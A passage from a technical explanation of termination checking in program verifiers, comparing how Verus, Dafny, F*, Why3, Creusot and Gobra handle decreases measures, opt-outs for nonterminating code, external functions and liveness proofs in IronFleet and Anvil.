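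| a struct, enum or tuple | a field whose type mentions the whole type or one of its type parameters |
| a spec function `f` used as a value | any result `f(i)` |
| a sequence `s` | an element `s[i]`, or a strictly smaller subrange |
| a vector `v` | `v@`, its contents as a mathematical sequence |

Verus is as strict about negative integers as F*. It does not accept a step from 8 to −2 as a decrease, so it rejects a loop whose measure runs 11, 6, 1, −4, although Dafny and Why3 accept it.

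Together, the rules for structs, vectors and sequences let a function recurse from a tree node to any of its children with the node itself as the measure. If a `Node` has a field `kids` of type `Vec<Node>`, the node is larger than `kids`, `kids` is larger than the sequence `kids@`, and the sequence is larger than each child in it.

A programmer can test the order with an expression, as in Dafny. This assertion holds:

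```
assert(decreases_to!(
    12int, 8int, 1int => 12int, 4int, 50000int));
```

The first components are equal and the second falls from 8 to 4, so the increase from 1 to 50,000 doesn't matter. Lexicographic comparison applies only to components separated by commas at the top level. A tuple in parentheses is a single value and follows the rule for structs, so (20, 9) does not decrease to (11, 15). For the Ackermann function, `decreases m, n` therefore works, but `decreases (m, n)` fails.

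Mutually recursive functions must have measures with the same number of components. Verus has no counterpart to Dafny's hidden ⊤, so the programmer adds constants instead. In one version of the parity functions in Verus' guide, `is_odd(i)` calls `is_even(i)` and negates the result. The argument stays the same, so `is_odd` gets the measure `abs(i), 1int` and `is_even` gets `abs(i), 0int`. When `is_even` calls `is_odd`, `i` moves one step closer to zero, so the second component may increase.

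The same technique covers Dafny's `Outer` and `Inner`, where `Outer(x)` passes on a number y of any size. Verus needs three components:

| Call | Caller's measure | Callee's measure | What falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| `Outer(x)` to `Inner(x, y)` | (x, 1, 0) | (x, 0, y) | second component |
| `Inner(x, y)` to `Inner(x, y-1)` | (x, 0, y) | (x, 0, y − 1) | third component |
| `Inner(x, 0)` to `Outer(x-1)` | (x, 0, 0) | (x − 1, 1, 0) | first component |

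### Limiting a definition with `when`

Some definitions terminate only for part of their argument type. The guide's `triangle` takes a natural number. If the programmer changes the type to `int`, which includes negative numbers, the measure `n` is no longer enough:

```
spec fn triangle(n: int) -> int
    decreases n
        when n >= 0
{
    if n == 0 { 0 } else { n + triangle(n - 1) }
}
```

Without the `when` line, Verus rejects this function. From −3 the recursion goes to −4, −5 and so on without reaching 0, and the step from −3 to −4 does not count as a decrease in the built-in order. With the line, Verus can assume `n >= 0` while it checks the measure. The recursive call happens only when n is not 0, so n is at least 1 there, and n − 1 is smaller and not negative.

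In exchange, Verus uses the definition only where the condition holds. Verus' *decreases … when … via …* describes the result as equivalent to a function with an extra branch:

```
if n >= 0 { /* the body above */ }
else { some_unknown_function(n) }
```

So `triangle(3)` is 6, and `triangle(-3)` is an unspecified integer. A spec function gives equal results for equal arguments, so a proof can use `triangle(-3) == triangle(-3)`. It cannot establish `triangle(-3) == -3 + triangle(-4)`, because the recursive equation does not apply to -3.

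This equation would have been harmless, because the formula n(n + 1)/2 satisfies it for negative numbers too and would make `triangle(-3)` equal to 3. The check rejects it anyway because it tests whether the measure decreases, not whether the equation has a solution. The same check has to reject `bogus`, whose equation no integer satisfies. A programmer who wants the value 3 has to use the formula or add a case for negative numbers.

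An unknown value fits how Verus treats spec functions in general. According to Lattuada and colleagues, Verus translates spec function calls directly into calls to functions in the solver's logic, where every function returns a value for every input. A spec function that divides by zero likewise returns some integer, though nobody can prove which.

The `when` condition is therefore not a precondition. A specification may mention `triangle(-3)` without causing an error, whereas Dafny and F* reject a call that violates a precondition. The mistake appears only when a proof needs the value. If an exec function accepts negative arguments and its postcondition says the result equals `triangle(n)`, Verus cannot prove any particular result correct, so no body can satisfy the contract and the programmer has to require `n >= 0`. For earlier warning, a spec function can have a `recommends` clause, a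 soft precondition that Verus checks only after some other part of a proof has failed.

### Proving that the measure falls

Sometimes the measure does fall but Verus cannot see it. The guide's example, slightly rewritten here, computes a logarithm to base 2, rounded down, with a bit shift:

```
spec fn log2(x: u64) -> int
    decreases x
{
    if x > 1 { 1 + log2(x >> 1) } else { 0 }
}
```

Shifting a number right by one bit halves it and drops any remainder. From 20 the argument runs 10, 5, 2, 1, and the result is 4. Verus has to prove that `x >> 1` is less than `x` whenever x is above 1, and its default reasoning about integers does not manage this. A separate mode for bit vectors does:

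```
assert(x > 1 ==> (x >> 1) < x) by(bit_vector);
```

This line usually goes in a `proof` block in the function's body, just before the recursive call. Such a block can help only with termination and cannot establish other facts about the function for use elsewhere.

The alternative is a `via` clause, which moves the argument out of the definition:

```
spec fn log2(x: u64) -> int
    decreases x
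    via log2_decreases
{ /* the body above */ }

#[via_fn]
proof fn log2_decreases(x: u64)
{
    assert(x > 1 ==> (x >> 1) < x) by(bit_vector);
}
```

The proof function must be in the same module, take the same arguments, and cover every recursive call in the body. The guide recommends the block inside the function in most cases. A `via` clause makes sense when people have to read the definition and trust it. Verus can prove that code matches a specification, but only a person can judge whether the specification is the intended one, and a specification without proof steps is easier to judge.

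Neither form waives anything. If the assertion in `log2_decreases` were false, Verus would report an error there.

### The default check on exec code

The endless loop that promises 42 looks like this in Verus:

```
fn answer() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42
{
    loop { }    // error: no decreases clause
}
```

A dummy clause such as `decreases 0int` would not satisfy Verus either, because 0 does not decrease to 0. The attribute removes the requirement:

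```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn answer() -> (r: u64)
    ensures r == 42
{
    loop { }
}
```

This version verifies. The attribute can also cover a whole module or crate, Rust's unit of compilation. A Rust attribute that begins with `#!` applies to whatever encloses it, so one line at the top of a crate turns off the check for every exec function in it, including any added later.

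Verus' guide calls this check a lint because it assumes that everything a function calls will return. A Verus version of `ask_ten`, the Why3 function with a loop of ten passes, shows how much depends on that assumption:

```
fn ask_ten() {
    let mut i: u64 = 0;
    while i < 10
        decreases 10 - i
    {
        let x = answer();
        assert(x == 42);
        i = i + 1;
    }
}
```

Verus accepts this function without an attribute because `10 - i` decreases on every pass, assuming `answer` returns. But `answer` doesn't return, so the program hangs on the first pass. For the same call, Why3 generates a subgoal that can't be proved, and Dafny requires `decreases *` on the caller.

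Exec code did not always need a measure. In their 2023 table of the three modes, Lattuada and colleagues list nontermination as permitted for exec code, without mentioning a default check, and their Fibonacci program contains a loop with no `decreases` clause. Here is that loop in current syntax, with the clause it needs today and without the invariants and proof steps that rule out overflow:

```
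while i < n
    invariant
        0 < i <= n,
        cur == fibo(i as nat),
        prev == fibo((i - 1) as nat),
    decreases n - i    // absent in 2023
{
    let new_cur = cur + prev;
    prev = cur;
    cur = new_cur;
    i = i + 1;
}
```

The default therefore arrived after that paper. Verus code from 2023 needs either new clauses like this one or the attribute.

The clause adds one line and catches a mistake that the 2023 rules allowed. Without it, the function still verifies if someone deletes the four assignments, even though it then hangs for every n above 1. The emptied multiplication loop in Pulse also verifies. Deleting only `i = i + 1` would fail under either set of rules, because `cur` would move ahead of `fibo(i)`.

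### `for` loops, closures, traits and locks

Why3 exempts `for` loops over a range of integers from its check. The Verus guide states its requirement for exec loops in general, so the quickest way to see whether an installed version supplies the measure itself is to verify this function:

```
fn ten_passes() {
    for i in 0..10 { }
}
```

An exec function can receive a closure, which is a Rust function used as a value, and call it. The exec function's own code doesn't determine which code the call will run, but this makes no difference to the lint, because Verus assumes that every callee returns, whether or not the program names it.

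That assumption can become circular. A trait in Rust, as in Dafny, declares methods that different types implement. Lattuada and colleagues use one to build an endless program, given here with other names:

```
trait Job { fn run(&self); }

fn start<A: Job>(job: &A) { job.run(); }

struct Repeater {}
impl Job for Repeater {
    fn run(&self) { start(self); }
}
```

This is the cycle from Dafny's FAQ, except that all the code can be in one module. No function calls itself by name, and Lattuada and colleagues note that `decreases` clauses alone would not catch the cycle. If a tool assumed that `start` returns when checking `run`, and that `run` returns when checking `start`, each check would be correct but the program would never stop. A user can test whether a given version of Verus links the trait call to its implementation by verifying these lines as exec code and seeing whether Verus requires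 a measure.

Spin locks are the clearest case for the attribute. A thread that wants the lock tries to take it, and tries again if another thread has it:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn lock(&self) {
    loop {
        if self.try_lock() { return; }
    }
}
```

A failed attempt to acquire the lock changes none of this thread's state, so no expression available to the function gets smaller. The loop ends only if the other thread releases the lock and this thread then acquires it. Limiting the number of attempts, as in Dafny's `hailUpTo`, would provide a termination measure, but every caller would have to handle failure.

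Callers of `lock` need no attribute, so two threads can deadlock while both run functions that passed the check with correct measures.

### Why exec code may diverge

Spec and proof functions cannot call exec functions, which keeps nonterminating exec code out of the logic. A loop like the one in `answer` can never be used to prove a step in a lemma or to compute a value in a definition.

Exec functions can, however, return proof objects. Verus represents the right to access a memory cell as a ghost object of type `PointsTo`. Only one part of a program may hold the object for a given cell, and it must present that object in order to write. An endless function can promise to create one from nothing:

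```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn forge() -> (p: Tracked<PointsTo<u64>>)
    ensures false
{
    loop { }
}
```

`Tracked` marks a ghost object that is still subject to Rust's ownership rules. Bies, Hance and Dreyer (2026) therefore use "tracked" as another name for proof mode in *Extending Verus with Logical Atomicity*.

Verus would let a caller of `forge` write to memory the caller does not own, or prove that 0 = 1. But the code after the call never runs. `forge` is exec code, so the compiler keeps the call, and the call never returns.

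Lattuada and colleagues proved a version of this separation for a small model language. One of their theorems is that evaluation of well-typed spec or proof code always terminates. The proof translates this code into the calculus of inductive constructions, the logic of the proof assistant Coq, where evaluation always terminates. The translation replaces each exec function with an empty placeholder, so nothing the function does, including looping, appears in the translated code.

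The model focuses on nontermination that no measure would reveal, such as that caused by recursive types like F*'s `knot`. Verus forbids these types if the function inside is a spec or proof function and permits them if it is exec. F* likewise permits them only if the function has the `Dv` effect. Dafny, Coq and Lean apply the restriction to all function types.

Another source is recursion through shared memory, as in the Dafny example with a function-valued field. In the model, only exec code may read the shared heap, even to make a ghost copy of its contents. Spec code may, however, freely copy what a permission records about its cell. Lattuada and colleagues write that this difference surprised them.

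The theorem does not cover the `decreases` check itself. The model language has recursive types but no recursive function definitions, so it has no measures to compare. The language also leaves out concurrency, preconditions and postconditions.

### A check that endless code could bypass

The argument about `forge` shows that code after an endless loop is safe, but it doesn't cover code before the loop if the relevant safety check comes after the loop. *VerusBelt* (Hance, Elbeheiry and colleagues, 2026), a machine-checked soundness proof for much of Verus' type system, found that for several years Verus had made the mistake of relying on such a check.

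The fault concerned `LocalInvariant`, a ghost container that typically holds a `PointsTo` object. Several parts of a program can refer to the same container, and exec code may open it, use the object inside, and put an object back before closing it. While the container is open, nothing else may destroy it and take its contents, because two parts of the program would then both hold what should be the only permission for one memory cell.

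Verus enforced this through Rust's lifetimes, which determine how long a reference remains valid. A reference to the container had to outlast the period in which the container was open, and Verus imposed that constraint at the point where the container closed. If the code between opening and closing looped forever, control never reached that point and the constraint had no effect. The steps before the loop still ran, but without the check that should have stopped them from taking the contents twice.

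Hance and colleagues show how to state the complete set of constraints without relying on the close. The episode shows that exec code can safely diverge only if every other rule of the verifier also works for code that never reaches its end. A rule that passes every test on terminating programs can still fail on code that doesn't terminate.

Their soundness theorem does not guarantee termination either. It guarantees that a verified function with no preconditions never exhibits undefined behaviour, such as a data race or a use of freed memory, and `loop { }` satisfies that. They leave `decreases` measures to future work, along with a system of credits that Verus uses to stop recursion through ghost functions stored in invariants. They also do not model the erasure of ghost code, so their proof could miss a bug they mention, in which Verus erases an infinite loop. Such a bug would undo the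 protection in `forge`, because the program would continue past the call.

### Is a lint enough?

Most Verus users write systems code, which provides the best argument for a lint. Hance and colleagues list a concurrent memory allocator, a persistent key-value store and a security module among the projects that use the tool's ghost types. In a program with locks, a large share of the functions may eventually reach a waiting loop. If each needed a mark, as in Dafny, the marks would appear on much of the program and give readers little information. In Verus, the programmer adds one attribute where the waiting happens, and the tool still checks the ordinary loops in all the other functions.

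A reviewer can also use the lint to argue that a whole program terminates, although Verus does not check this argument. It applies to a crate that never uses the attribute, has no hidden recursion through traits or closures, and calls no outside functions that fail to return. Its functions that call nothing else in the crate terminate, so the functions that call only those also terminate, and so on up to `main`, with the measures covering each recursive group.

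A single exception, made by an attribute on a function near the bottom of the call chain, breaks the termination argument for every function above it without changing their contracts or verification results. A library update can introduce such an exception, and so can a function marked `external_body`, whose body Verus ignores. Anyone who relies on `ask_ten` to return has to read `answer` and then everything that `answer` calls.

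Creusot, the Rust verifier built on Why3, does not check termination by default, unlike Verus, and accepts a Rust function much like `answer`. If a programmer adds the attribute `terminates` to a function, Creusot lets that function call only functions that also have the attribute. Creusot therefore checks that callees terminate, which Verus assumes. According to the 2024 version of Creusot's guide, a function marked `terminates` could not contain loops and had to use recursion with a variant instead, though a later version might lift this restriction.

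Verus could in principle keep the lint as the default and offer a mark like Creusot's for functions that must return. The exec termination chapter of its guide documents only the attribute that turns the check off. A programmer who needs an unconditional guarantee that one function terminates therefore has to inspect its callees by hand or move the computation into a spec function, which always terminates but cannot be run.

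## Which opt-outs a caller can see

A programmer who calls a verified function usually reads its contract, not its body. The tool and the opt-out determine whether the contract shows that the termination proof was waived.

The helper, `isqrt`, is specified to return the integer square root of n, the largest r whose square is at most n, but it never returns. The caller, `side`, adds 1 to the root to get the side of a square grid with more than n cells. For n = 10, the root should be 3 and the side 4, giving 16 cells. A correct `isqrt` could start at r = 0 and add 1 until (r + 1)² exceeds n. If the programmer forgets to add 1, the loop runs forever for every positive n. The versions below use a bare endless loop or call because it is shorter.

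### The same two functions in four tools

In Dafny, the programmer writes the star three times:

```
method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
  ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
  decreases *
{
  r := 0;
  while true
    decreases *
  { }
}

method Side(n: nat) returns (s: nat)
  ensures n < s * s
  decreases *
{
  var r := Isqrt(n);
  s := r + 1;
}
```

Dafny rejects `Side` without its `decreases *` clause, so someone who reads only the signature learns that the method might not return and that, if it does, the grid is large enough.

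In F*, the same information is in the type:

```
let rec isqrt (n:nat)
  : Dv (r:nat{r * r <= n /\ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)})
  = isqrt n

let side (n:nat) : Dv (s:nat{n < s * s})
  = let r = isqrt n in r + 1
```

If the programmer declares `side` as `Tot`, F* reports an error. If they leave out the result type, F* infers `Dv`, and a reader has to query F* to see that effect. A version of `isqrt` that stores its result in memory could have the effect `ST` instead. `side` would then need `ST` or a larger effect, and a reader who didn't know that F*'s state effects include divergence couldn't tell from it that `side` may diverge.

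Why3 requires a clause on each function:

```
let isqrt (n: int) : int
  requires { n >= 0 }
  diverges
  ensures  { result * result <= n
             < (result + 1) * (result + 1) }
= while true do () done;
  0

let side (n: int) : int
  requires { n >= 0 }
  diverges
  ensures  { n < result * result }
= isqrt n + 1
```

If `side` lacks the `diverges` clause, Why3 gives a warning and, as Paskevich specified, generates a `false` subgoal at the call. The clause doesn't indicate how likely divergence is. Why3's test file *while_break_bool.mlw* has a function marked `diverges` that draws random Booleans until it gets a false one. With a fair generator, it would almost always return within a few draws, but its contract has the same clause as the contract of `isqrt`, which never terminates.

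Verus is the only one of the four in which the ordinary opt-out leaves the caller unmarked:

```
#[verifier::exec_allows_no_decreases_clause]
fn isqrt(n: u64) -> (r: u32)
    ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
{
    loop { }
}

fn side(n: u64) -> (s: u64)
    ensures n < s * s
{
    isqrt(n) as u64 + 1
}
```

The signature of `side` would be the same if `isqrt` terminated. A reader can tell from it that any result is correct, but not whether the call returns.

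### Unmarked callers in the stricter tools

Dafny, F* and Why3 also have ways to leave `side` unmarked. In Dafny, the programmer can move `Isqrt` into a trait and use the waiver for traits that other modules implement:

```
module Library {
  trait {:termination false} Rooter {
    method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
      ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
  }
  method Side(x: Rooter, n: nat) returns (s: nat)
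    ensures s > 0
    ensures (s - 1) * (s - 1) <= n < s * s
  { var r := x.Isqrt(n); s := r + 1; }
}
module App {
  import opened Library
  class Circular extends Rooter {
    method Isqrt(n: nat) returns (r: nat)
      ensures r * r <= n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)
    { var s := Side(this, n); r := s - 1; }
  }
}
```

`Side` returns the result of `Isqrt` plus 1, and `Isqrt` returns the result of `Side` minus 1. Both proofs succeed because each contract follows from the other, but a call to either method never returns, even though neither has a star. The waiver hides only recursion through the trait, so a `while true` loop inside `Circular` would still need a star.

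In F*, the gap at top level has a similar effect:

```
let root10 : (r:nat{r * r <= 10 /\ 10 < (r + 1) * (r + 1)})
  = isqrt 10

let side10 () : Tot nat = root10 + 1
```

F* warns about `root10` but accepts `side10` as total. The logic stays consistent in this case because 3 has the same type as `root10`. The program hangs while initializing the constant, before anything can call `side10`.

Why3's `[@vc:divergent]` removes the termination obligation from `isqrt` but probably leaves its divergence effect in place. An unmarked `side` would then have a `false` subgoal, but its author could remove that too:

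```
let side (n: int) : int
  requires { n >= 0 }
  ensures  { n < result * result }
= [@vc:divergent] isqrt n + 1
```

A reader of this contract sees no sign of divergence, although the attribute is visible in the body.

The table shows whether a caller can see each opt-out. It omits general waivers such as `assume` statements, which can suppress any proof, including a termination proof.

| Opt-out | On the helper | On the caller | What the caller's signature shows |
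|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny `decreases *` | star on loop and method | star | may not return |
| Dafny `{:termination false}` | attribute on its trait | nothing | nothing |
| Dafny `@AssumeCrossModuleTermination` | annotation on its class | nothing | nothing |
| F* `Dv` | effect in its type | `Dv` or a larger effect, written or inferred | may not return |
| F* state effects, `ML`, Pulse's `stt` | effect in its type | an effect that includes it | may not return, if the reader knows the effect |
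| F* constant defined by a `Dv` call | `Dv` | nothing, but F* warns at the constant | nothing |
| Why3 `diverges` | clause | clause | may not return |
| Why3 `[@vc:divergent]` | attribute in the body | probably `diverges`, or the attribute in its own body | may not return with the clause, nothing with the attribute |
| Verus `exec_allows_no_decreases_clause` | attribute | nothing | nothing |
| Verus `assume_termination` | attribute | nothing | nothing |

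The `assume_termination` attribute in the last row makes Verus assume that an exec function terminates even without a measure. According to Verus' *Attributes*, it is "currently unneeded" because Verus does not check that callees terminate.

### What a function loses when its callee opts out

A function that calls code marked `decreases *` (Dafny), `Dv` (F*) or `diverges` (Why3) must have the same mark, so a function without it keeps its termination guarantee. Other opt-outs leave callers unmarked, which weakens the guarantee even for functions that don't use an opt-out themselves.

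This is because `side` returns only if its own loops and recursion end and every call it makes returns. A termination measure proves only the first condition. Dafny, F* and Why3 ensure the second by requiring a mark on every caller of code that might not terminate. In a program without hidden waivers, if `side` has no mark, everything it calls, directly or indirectly, therefore returns too. Verus proves only that `side` returns if `isqrt` returns, and that condition does not appear in the contract.

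A library update shows the practical difference. Suppose version 1 of a library has a correct `isqrt` with a decreasing measure, so `side` needs no mark in any of the tools. Version 2 replaces it with the endless loop and the usual opt-out. Someone then verifies the program that contains `side` again, without changing it:

- Dafny reports a missing star on `Side`.
- F* reports that `side` is not total.
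- Why3 gives a warning and a goal that no prover can prove.
- Verus reports success, as before.

The author of the Verus program used no opt-out and changed no code, yet `side` no longer returns.

A reader who knows that the check is only a lint will not be misled, but has to read the source of everything `side` can reach, which contracts are supposed to make unnecessary.

Dafny's trait waivers are rarer but in one respect more misleading. Users can normally assume that a method without `decreases *` terminates. A single waiver in a library makes that assumption unsafe for every method that can reach a call through the trait, and the methods' contracts don't show which ones are affected.

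None of this affects the value that `side` returns. If the call returns, n < s² holds in all four tools. Verus lets specifications mention some exec functions without making proofs depend on whether those functions terminate. An exec function with a `returns` clause can have the attribute `allow_in_spec`, and Verus then treats a call in a specification as the value in that clause. If `isqrt` had the clause `returns root(n)`, where `root` is a spec function, proofs would use `root`, which always terminates, instead of the loop in `isqrt`.

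The loss also depends on how much other code a function calls. Cryspen's *Verifying a real world Rust crate* (2025) describes work on a crate that computes greatest common divisors, where the two main goals were to prove termination and the absence of panics, which are Rust's way of stopping on an error. Cryspen first used F* with its own tool hax, then tried Verus and two other verifiers on the same code. The lint in Verus is enough for a computation that calls no outside code and contains no opt-out, because there are no unproved callees that it must assume terminate. That assumption makes up most of the termination argument for a server built on dozens of libraries.

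### Functions from outside the verified program

Every real program eventually calls code that the verifier cannot see, such as an operating system function or a C library. All four tools let the programmer declare such a function with a contract and no verified body. By default they all assume that it terminates:

| Tool | Declaration | Default | How to declare divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dafny | `{:extern}` method without a body | terminates | `decreases *` |
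| F* | `assume val` | terminates if the type names no other effect | `Dv` in the type |
| Why3 | `val` | terminates | `diverges` |
| Verus | `external_body` or an assumed specification | terminates | no mark that callers inherit |

According to Dafny's *Attributes*, `{:extern}` affects, among other things, whether a declaration may lack a body. Dafny checks calls using the method's contract, so it treats an external method without `decreases *` like any terminating method that makes no recursive calls. If the method has `decreases *`, the usual rule for callers applies. Functions cannot have `decreases *`, so external code that may not terminate should not be declared as a function.

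In F*, the declaration is a type:

```
assume val isqrt (n:nat)
  : Dv (r:nat{r * r <= n /\ n < (r + 1) * (r + 1)})
```

If the programmer forgets `Dv`, F* treats the function as total and lets proofs and total code call it. For `isqrt`, this is a false claim about the outside code but doesn't create a contradiction, because every natural number has an integer square root. Assuming a total function of type `unit -> False` would create a contradiction, but the same function marked `Dv` would be as harmless as `dv_false`.

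The default for Why3 is visible in Filliâtre, in *An example from EWD 673*, a program based on a paper by Edsger Dijkstra about termination. Two natural numbers x and y control the loop. Whenever x is positive, the loop lowers it by 1 and replaces y with an arbitrary natural number. Then it lowers y by 1 if y is positive. The variant is the pair x, y. The arbitrary number comes from this declaration:

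```
val any_nat () : int
  ensures { result >= 0 }
```

Why3 does not appear to treat a plain `val` as possibly divergent. If it did, the function that calls `any_nat`, which has no body, would need a `diverges` clause, and it has none. Debian's copy of the WhyML grammar lists `diverges` with `ensures` as a contract clause, so the programmer can declare possible divergence alongside the postcondition.

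Verus' *Assumptions and trusted components* divides trusted functions by mode. A proof function with `external_body` is an axiom. An exec function with `external_body` has an assumed specification, and `external_fn_specification` also introduces one. Neither form adds a termination assumption, since Verus already assumes that all callees return. A programmer can write `false` as the postcondition of a function that never returns. That postcondition would be wrong for a function that only sometimes hangs, such as one that waits for a network message, because it would let callers prove anything in the runs where the message arrives.

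Outside code can also call back into the program. If the C version of `isqrt` calls the verified `side`, the two form the same cycle as in the Dafny trait example, but no verifier reads the C half. Declaring the outside function as possibly divergent covers this case in Dafny, F* and Why3, but in Verus someone has to read the C code.

### Creusot and Gobra

Creusot, the Rust verifier built on Why3, still requires a termination proof only for functions marked with an attribute. That attribute was `terminates` in the 2024 manual and is now `#[check(terminates)]`, according to Creusot's *check*. Functions marked with it can now also call functions that are allowed in ghost code.

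In the example, Creusot accepts both `side` and `isqrt`, which contains an endless loop, when neither has the attribute, so a reader can't tell from either signature whether the function terminates. With the attribute on `side`, Creusot rejects the call to `isqrt`. With it on `isqrt` as well, Creusot accepts the call but rejects the endless loop.

The newer documentation is inconsistent about loops. According to the page on `check`, functions with the attribute cannot contain loops or recursion, though these limits may go away. But Creusot's *variant* page has an example with `#[check(terminates)]` on a function whose `while` loop counts x down to 0, with x as the variant. The variant and invariant are in comments, with a note to pretend that they are active, so the example does not settle what the tool accepts. Running Creusot on a correct `isqrt` with a loop would show which page matches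 an installed version.

Creusot also checks for the trait cycle that Dafny's waivers let through. A generic function `g` may call a trait method `f` whose implementation depends on the type `g` is used with. According to Creusot's *Quickstart*, which describes the older attribute, Creusot checks for cycles once the implementation is determined. If the `f` for 32-bit integers calls `g` for 32-bit integers, Creusot reports an error.

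When Creusot cannot see a library's function bodies, it assumes that the library passed its own recursion check and that a generic function calls every method of the traits it mentions. The second assumption can cause an error in a harmless program if the generic function does not call all of those methods.

Gobra, a verifier for Go, checks termination only if the programmer adds `decreases` to a function or loop. Gobra's *Termination*, a chapter of its tutorial, also describes `decreases _`, which makes Gobra assume termination without checking it. With this opt-out, the example looks as follows:

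```
// @ requires n >= 0
// @ ensures r*r <= n && n < (r+1)*(r+1)
// @ decreases _
func isqrt(n int) (r int) { return isqrt(n) }

// @ requires n >= 0
// @ ensures n < s*s
// @ decreases
func side(n int) (s int) { return isqrt(n) + 1 }
```

`side` now has an explicit but false claim that it terminates. In Verus, its contract at least has no such claim. The tutorial gives a similar warning, using a Fibonacci function that calls itself with the same argument because of a typo (`n-0` for `n-1`). A client calls this function and then calls `doSomethingVeryImportant`. Gobra verifies that the client terminates, but `doSomethingVeryImportant` never runs.

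The tutorial gives two justifications for the underscore. Another tool may have already proved termination, or a team verifying a large code base step by step may have to assume something about the parts it has not reached.

An older version of Gobra's tutorial also warns that a pure function, which specifications can use, lets Gobra prove anything if it has `decreases _` and the postcondition `false`. Dafny avoids this inconsistency by not allowing `decreases *` on functions.

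The older version also describes a more precise mark, in which a clause ends with `if` and a condition. This lets a programmer prove termination for some arguments and assume it for others. Once a call satisfies the condition for a proved measure, that measure must decrease in every further recursive call, and those calls cannot rely on the assumption instead. Dafny's `decreases *` has no such condition.

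### Limits that a termination proof does not cover

Suppose `isqrt` is correct, every function it calls has a measure, and no code uses an opt-out. A call can still fail to return, because the proof assumes unlimited time and memory.

A recursive function can exhaust the stack, the memory that holds data for calls in progress, even if its measure decreases at every call. For example, a recursive `isqrt` might try r = 0, then 1, then 2, with one nested call for each candidate. If each call uses 64 bytes of an 8-megabyte stack, the stack is full after 131,072 calls. The program crashes for n above about 17 billion, which is small for a 64-bit integer, unless the compiler turns the recursion into a loop.

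Heap memory, which holds data such as growing arrays, can also run out. A machine with 16 gigabytes cannot hold more than about 2.1 billion 8-byte numbers, but a verified loop may append any number of them to a vector. Creusot's documentation is unusually explicit about this gap. Rust limits the length of a vector, and `Vec::push`, which appends an element, panics if the vector would exceed that limit. Creusot doesn't check for this because, according to its documentation, doing so would be "very annoying", so verified code may still panic there.

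In executable code, this omission does not let the program act on a false conclusion, because execution stops at the failed `push`. Ghost code never runs, so it lacks this protection. The guide gives an example of a ghost loop that appends more elements than the maximum vector length. The vector's length is then within the limit by definition but above it by counting, and the verifier can prove anything from this contradiction. Creusot therefore keeps `Vec::push` out of ghost code and offers mathematical sequences, which have no maximum length.

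A terminating function may also take too long to be of any use. Three correct versions of `isqrt` search for the root of 2^64 − 1 in different ways, with arithmetic wide enough to avoid overflow:

| Method | Steps | Time at a billion steps a second |
|---|---|---|
| halve the range from 0 to 2^32 until one candidate remains | 32 | 32 nanoseconds |
| count up from 0 | about 4.3 billion | about 4.3 seconds |
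| count down from n | about 2^64 | about 585 years |

All three versions have a decreasing measure. The halving search has the width of the remaining range, the upward count has n − r, and the version that takes 585 years has the simplest measure, the candidate itself.

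## Programs that are meant to run forever

A web server should keep answering requests until someone shuts it down, and an interpreter has to run for as long as the program it interprets. The main loop of such a program needs an opt-out because it has no decreasing measure. Opting out loses little, since nobody is waiting for the loop to return. Users do need an answer to each request, which is a liveness property (something required eventually happens) rather than a safety property (nothing wrong ever happens).

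A postcondition can't express liveness for an endless loop. A server that answers every request and one that discards every request satisfy the same postconditions if neither returns. Proving that a server answers every request requires a different kind of specification.

### IronFleet: an endless loop around a verified step

Hawblitzel, Howell and colleagues, in *IronFleet* (2015), verified two distributed systems in Dafny. IronRSL runs copies of one application on several machines so that it survives failures, and IronKV is a key-value store spread over several machines. Each machine, or host, runs this main loop, shortened here:

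```
method Main() {
  var s := ImplInit();
  while (true)
    invariant ImplInvariant(s);
  {
    s, ios_performed := ImplNext(s);
    assert ReductionObligation(ios_performed);
  }
}
```

The published listing has no `decreases *`, which current Dafny would require on both the loop and `Main`. In each step, `ImplNext` receives packets, updates the host's state and sends packets. Its contract relates the old state to the new one through `HostNext`, a predicate that describes the steps the protocol allows. The assertion checks, among other things, that a step receives all its packets before it sends any. An informal argument then lets the proof treat each step as atomic, although the hosts run at the same time.

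Hawblitzel and colleagues do not mention a termination proof for `ImplNext`. Dafny requires one by default, so `ImplNext` terminates if its declaration does not include `decreases *` and the network functions it calls return.

The liveness proof is separate and concerns the protocol. It models an execution as an infinite sequence of states, following the temporal logic of actions (TLA), a logic for reasoning about how systems change over time. In a small example, hosts pass a lock around, and the required property is:

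∀h. ∀i ≥ 0. ∃j ≥ i. host h holds the lock in state j

So whatever has happened up to state i, every host will still get the lock at some later point. Most of a proof like this is a chain of claims that one condition, C, eventually leads to another, D. Each link needs three facts:

1. C stays true until D becomes true.
2. A certain action makes D true if it occurs while C holds.
3. That action occurs infinitely often.

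The first two involve only pairs of neighbouring states, so the prover can handle them like ordinary invariants. The third comes from a scheduler inside `HostNext` that runs the actions in rotation. IronRSL has ten actions, so if its loop ran 1,000 times a second, each action would occur 100 times a second.

This argument fails if a single call to `ImplNext` hangs, because that host then performs no further actions. The liveness proof for IronKV therefore assumes that each host's loop runs infinitely often. The proof for IronRSL assumes that enough hosts eventually run their loops at some minimum frequency, and that messages between them arrive within some maximum delay. Under these and a few further assumptions, a client that keeps sending a request to all the hosts eventually gets a reply.

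Proving that the step terminates supports IronKV's assumption but is not enough to support IronRSL's. A step that terminates can still delay the loop for centuries, like the slowest version of `isqrt`. Hawblitzel and colleagues leave bounding the loop's running time to future work.

### Anvil: from a temporal formula to Rust code

Kubernetes, a system for managing clusters of machines, relies on programs called controllers. A controller repeatedly compares the state of the cluster with a description of the desired state and corrects any differences. Sun, Ma and colleagues, in *Anvil* (2024), give an example of a controller with a common fault:

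```
if !server_service_exists() {
    create_service();
    create_configMap();
}
create_statefulset();
```

If the controller crashes between the first two creations, it restarts, finds that the service already exists, and skips both creations. The configuration stays missing no matter how often this code runs. Every later run terminates, so a termination check would not detect the bug.

Anvil is a framework for writing controllers in Rust and verifying them with Verus. Its specification rules out this fault:

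∀d. □(□desire(d) ⇒ ◇□match(d))

The symbol □ means "now and always in the future", and ◇ means "now or at some point in the future". The formula means that if d stays the desired state, the cluster eventually matches d and continues to match it. An early version of the team's controller for RabbitMQ, a message broker, could violate the second part. It could give services from two RabbitMQ clusters the same name, and then it changed the shared service back and forth between two descriptions, so neither cluster stayed in its desired state.

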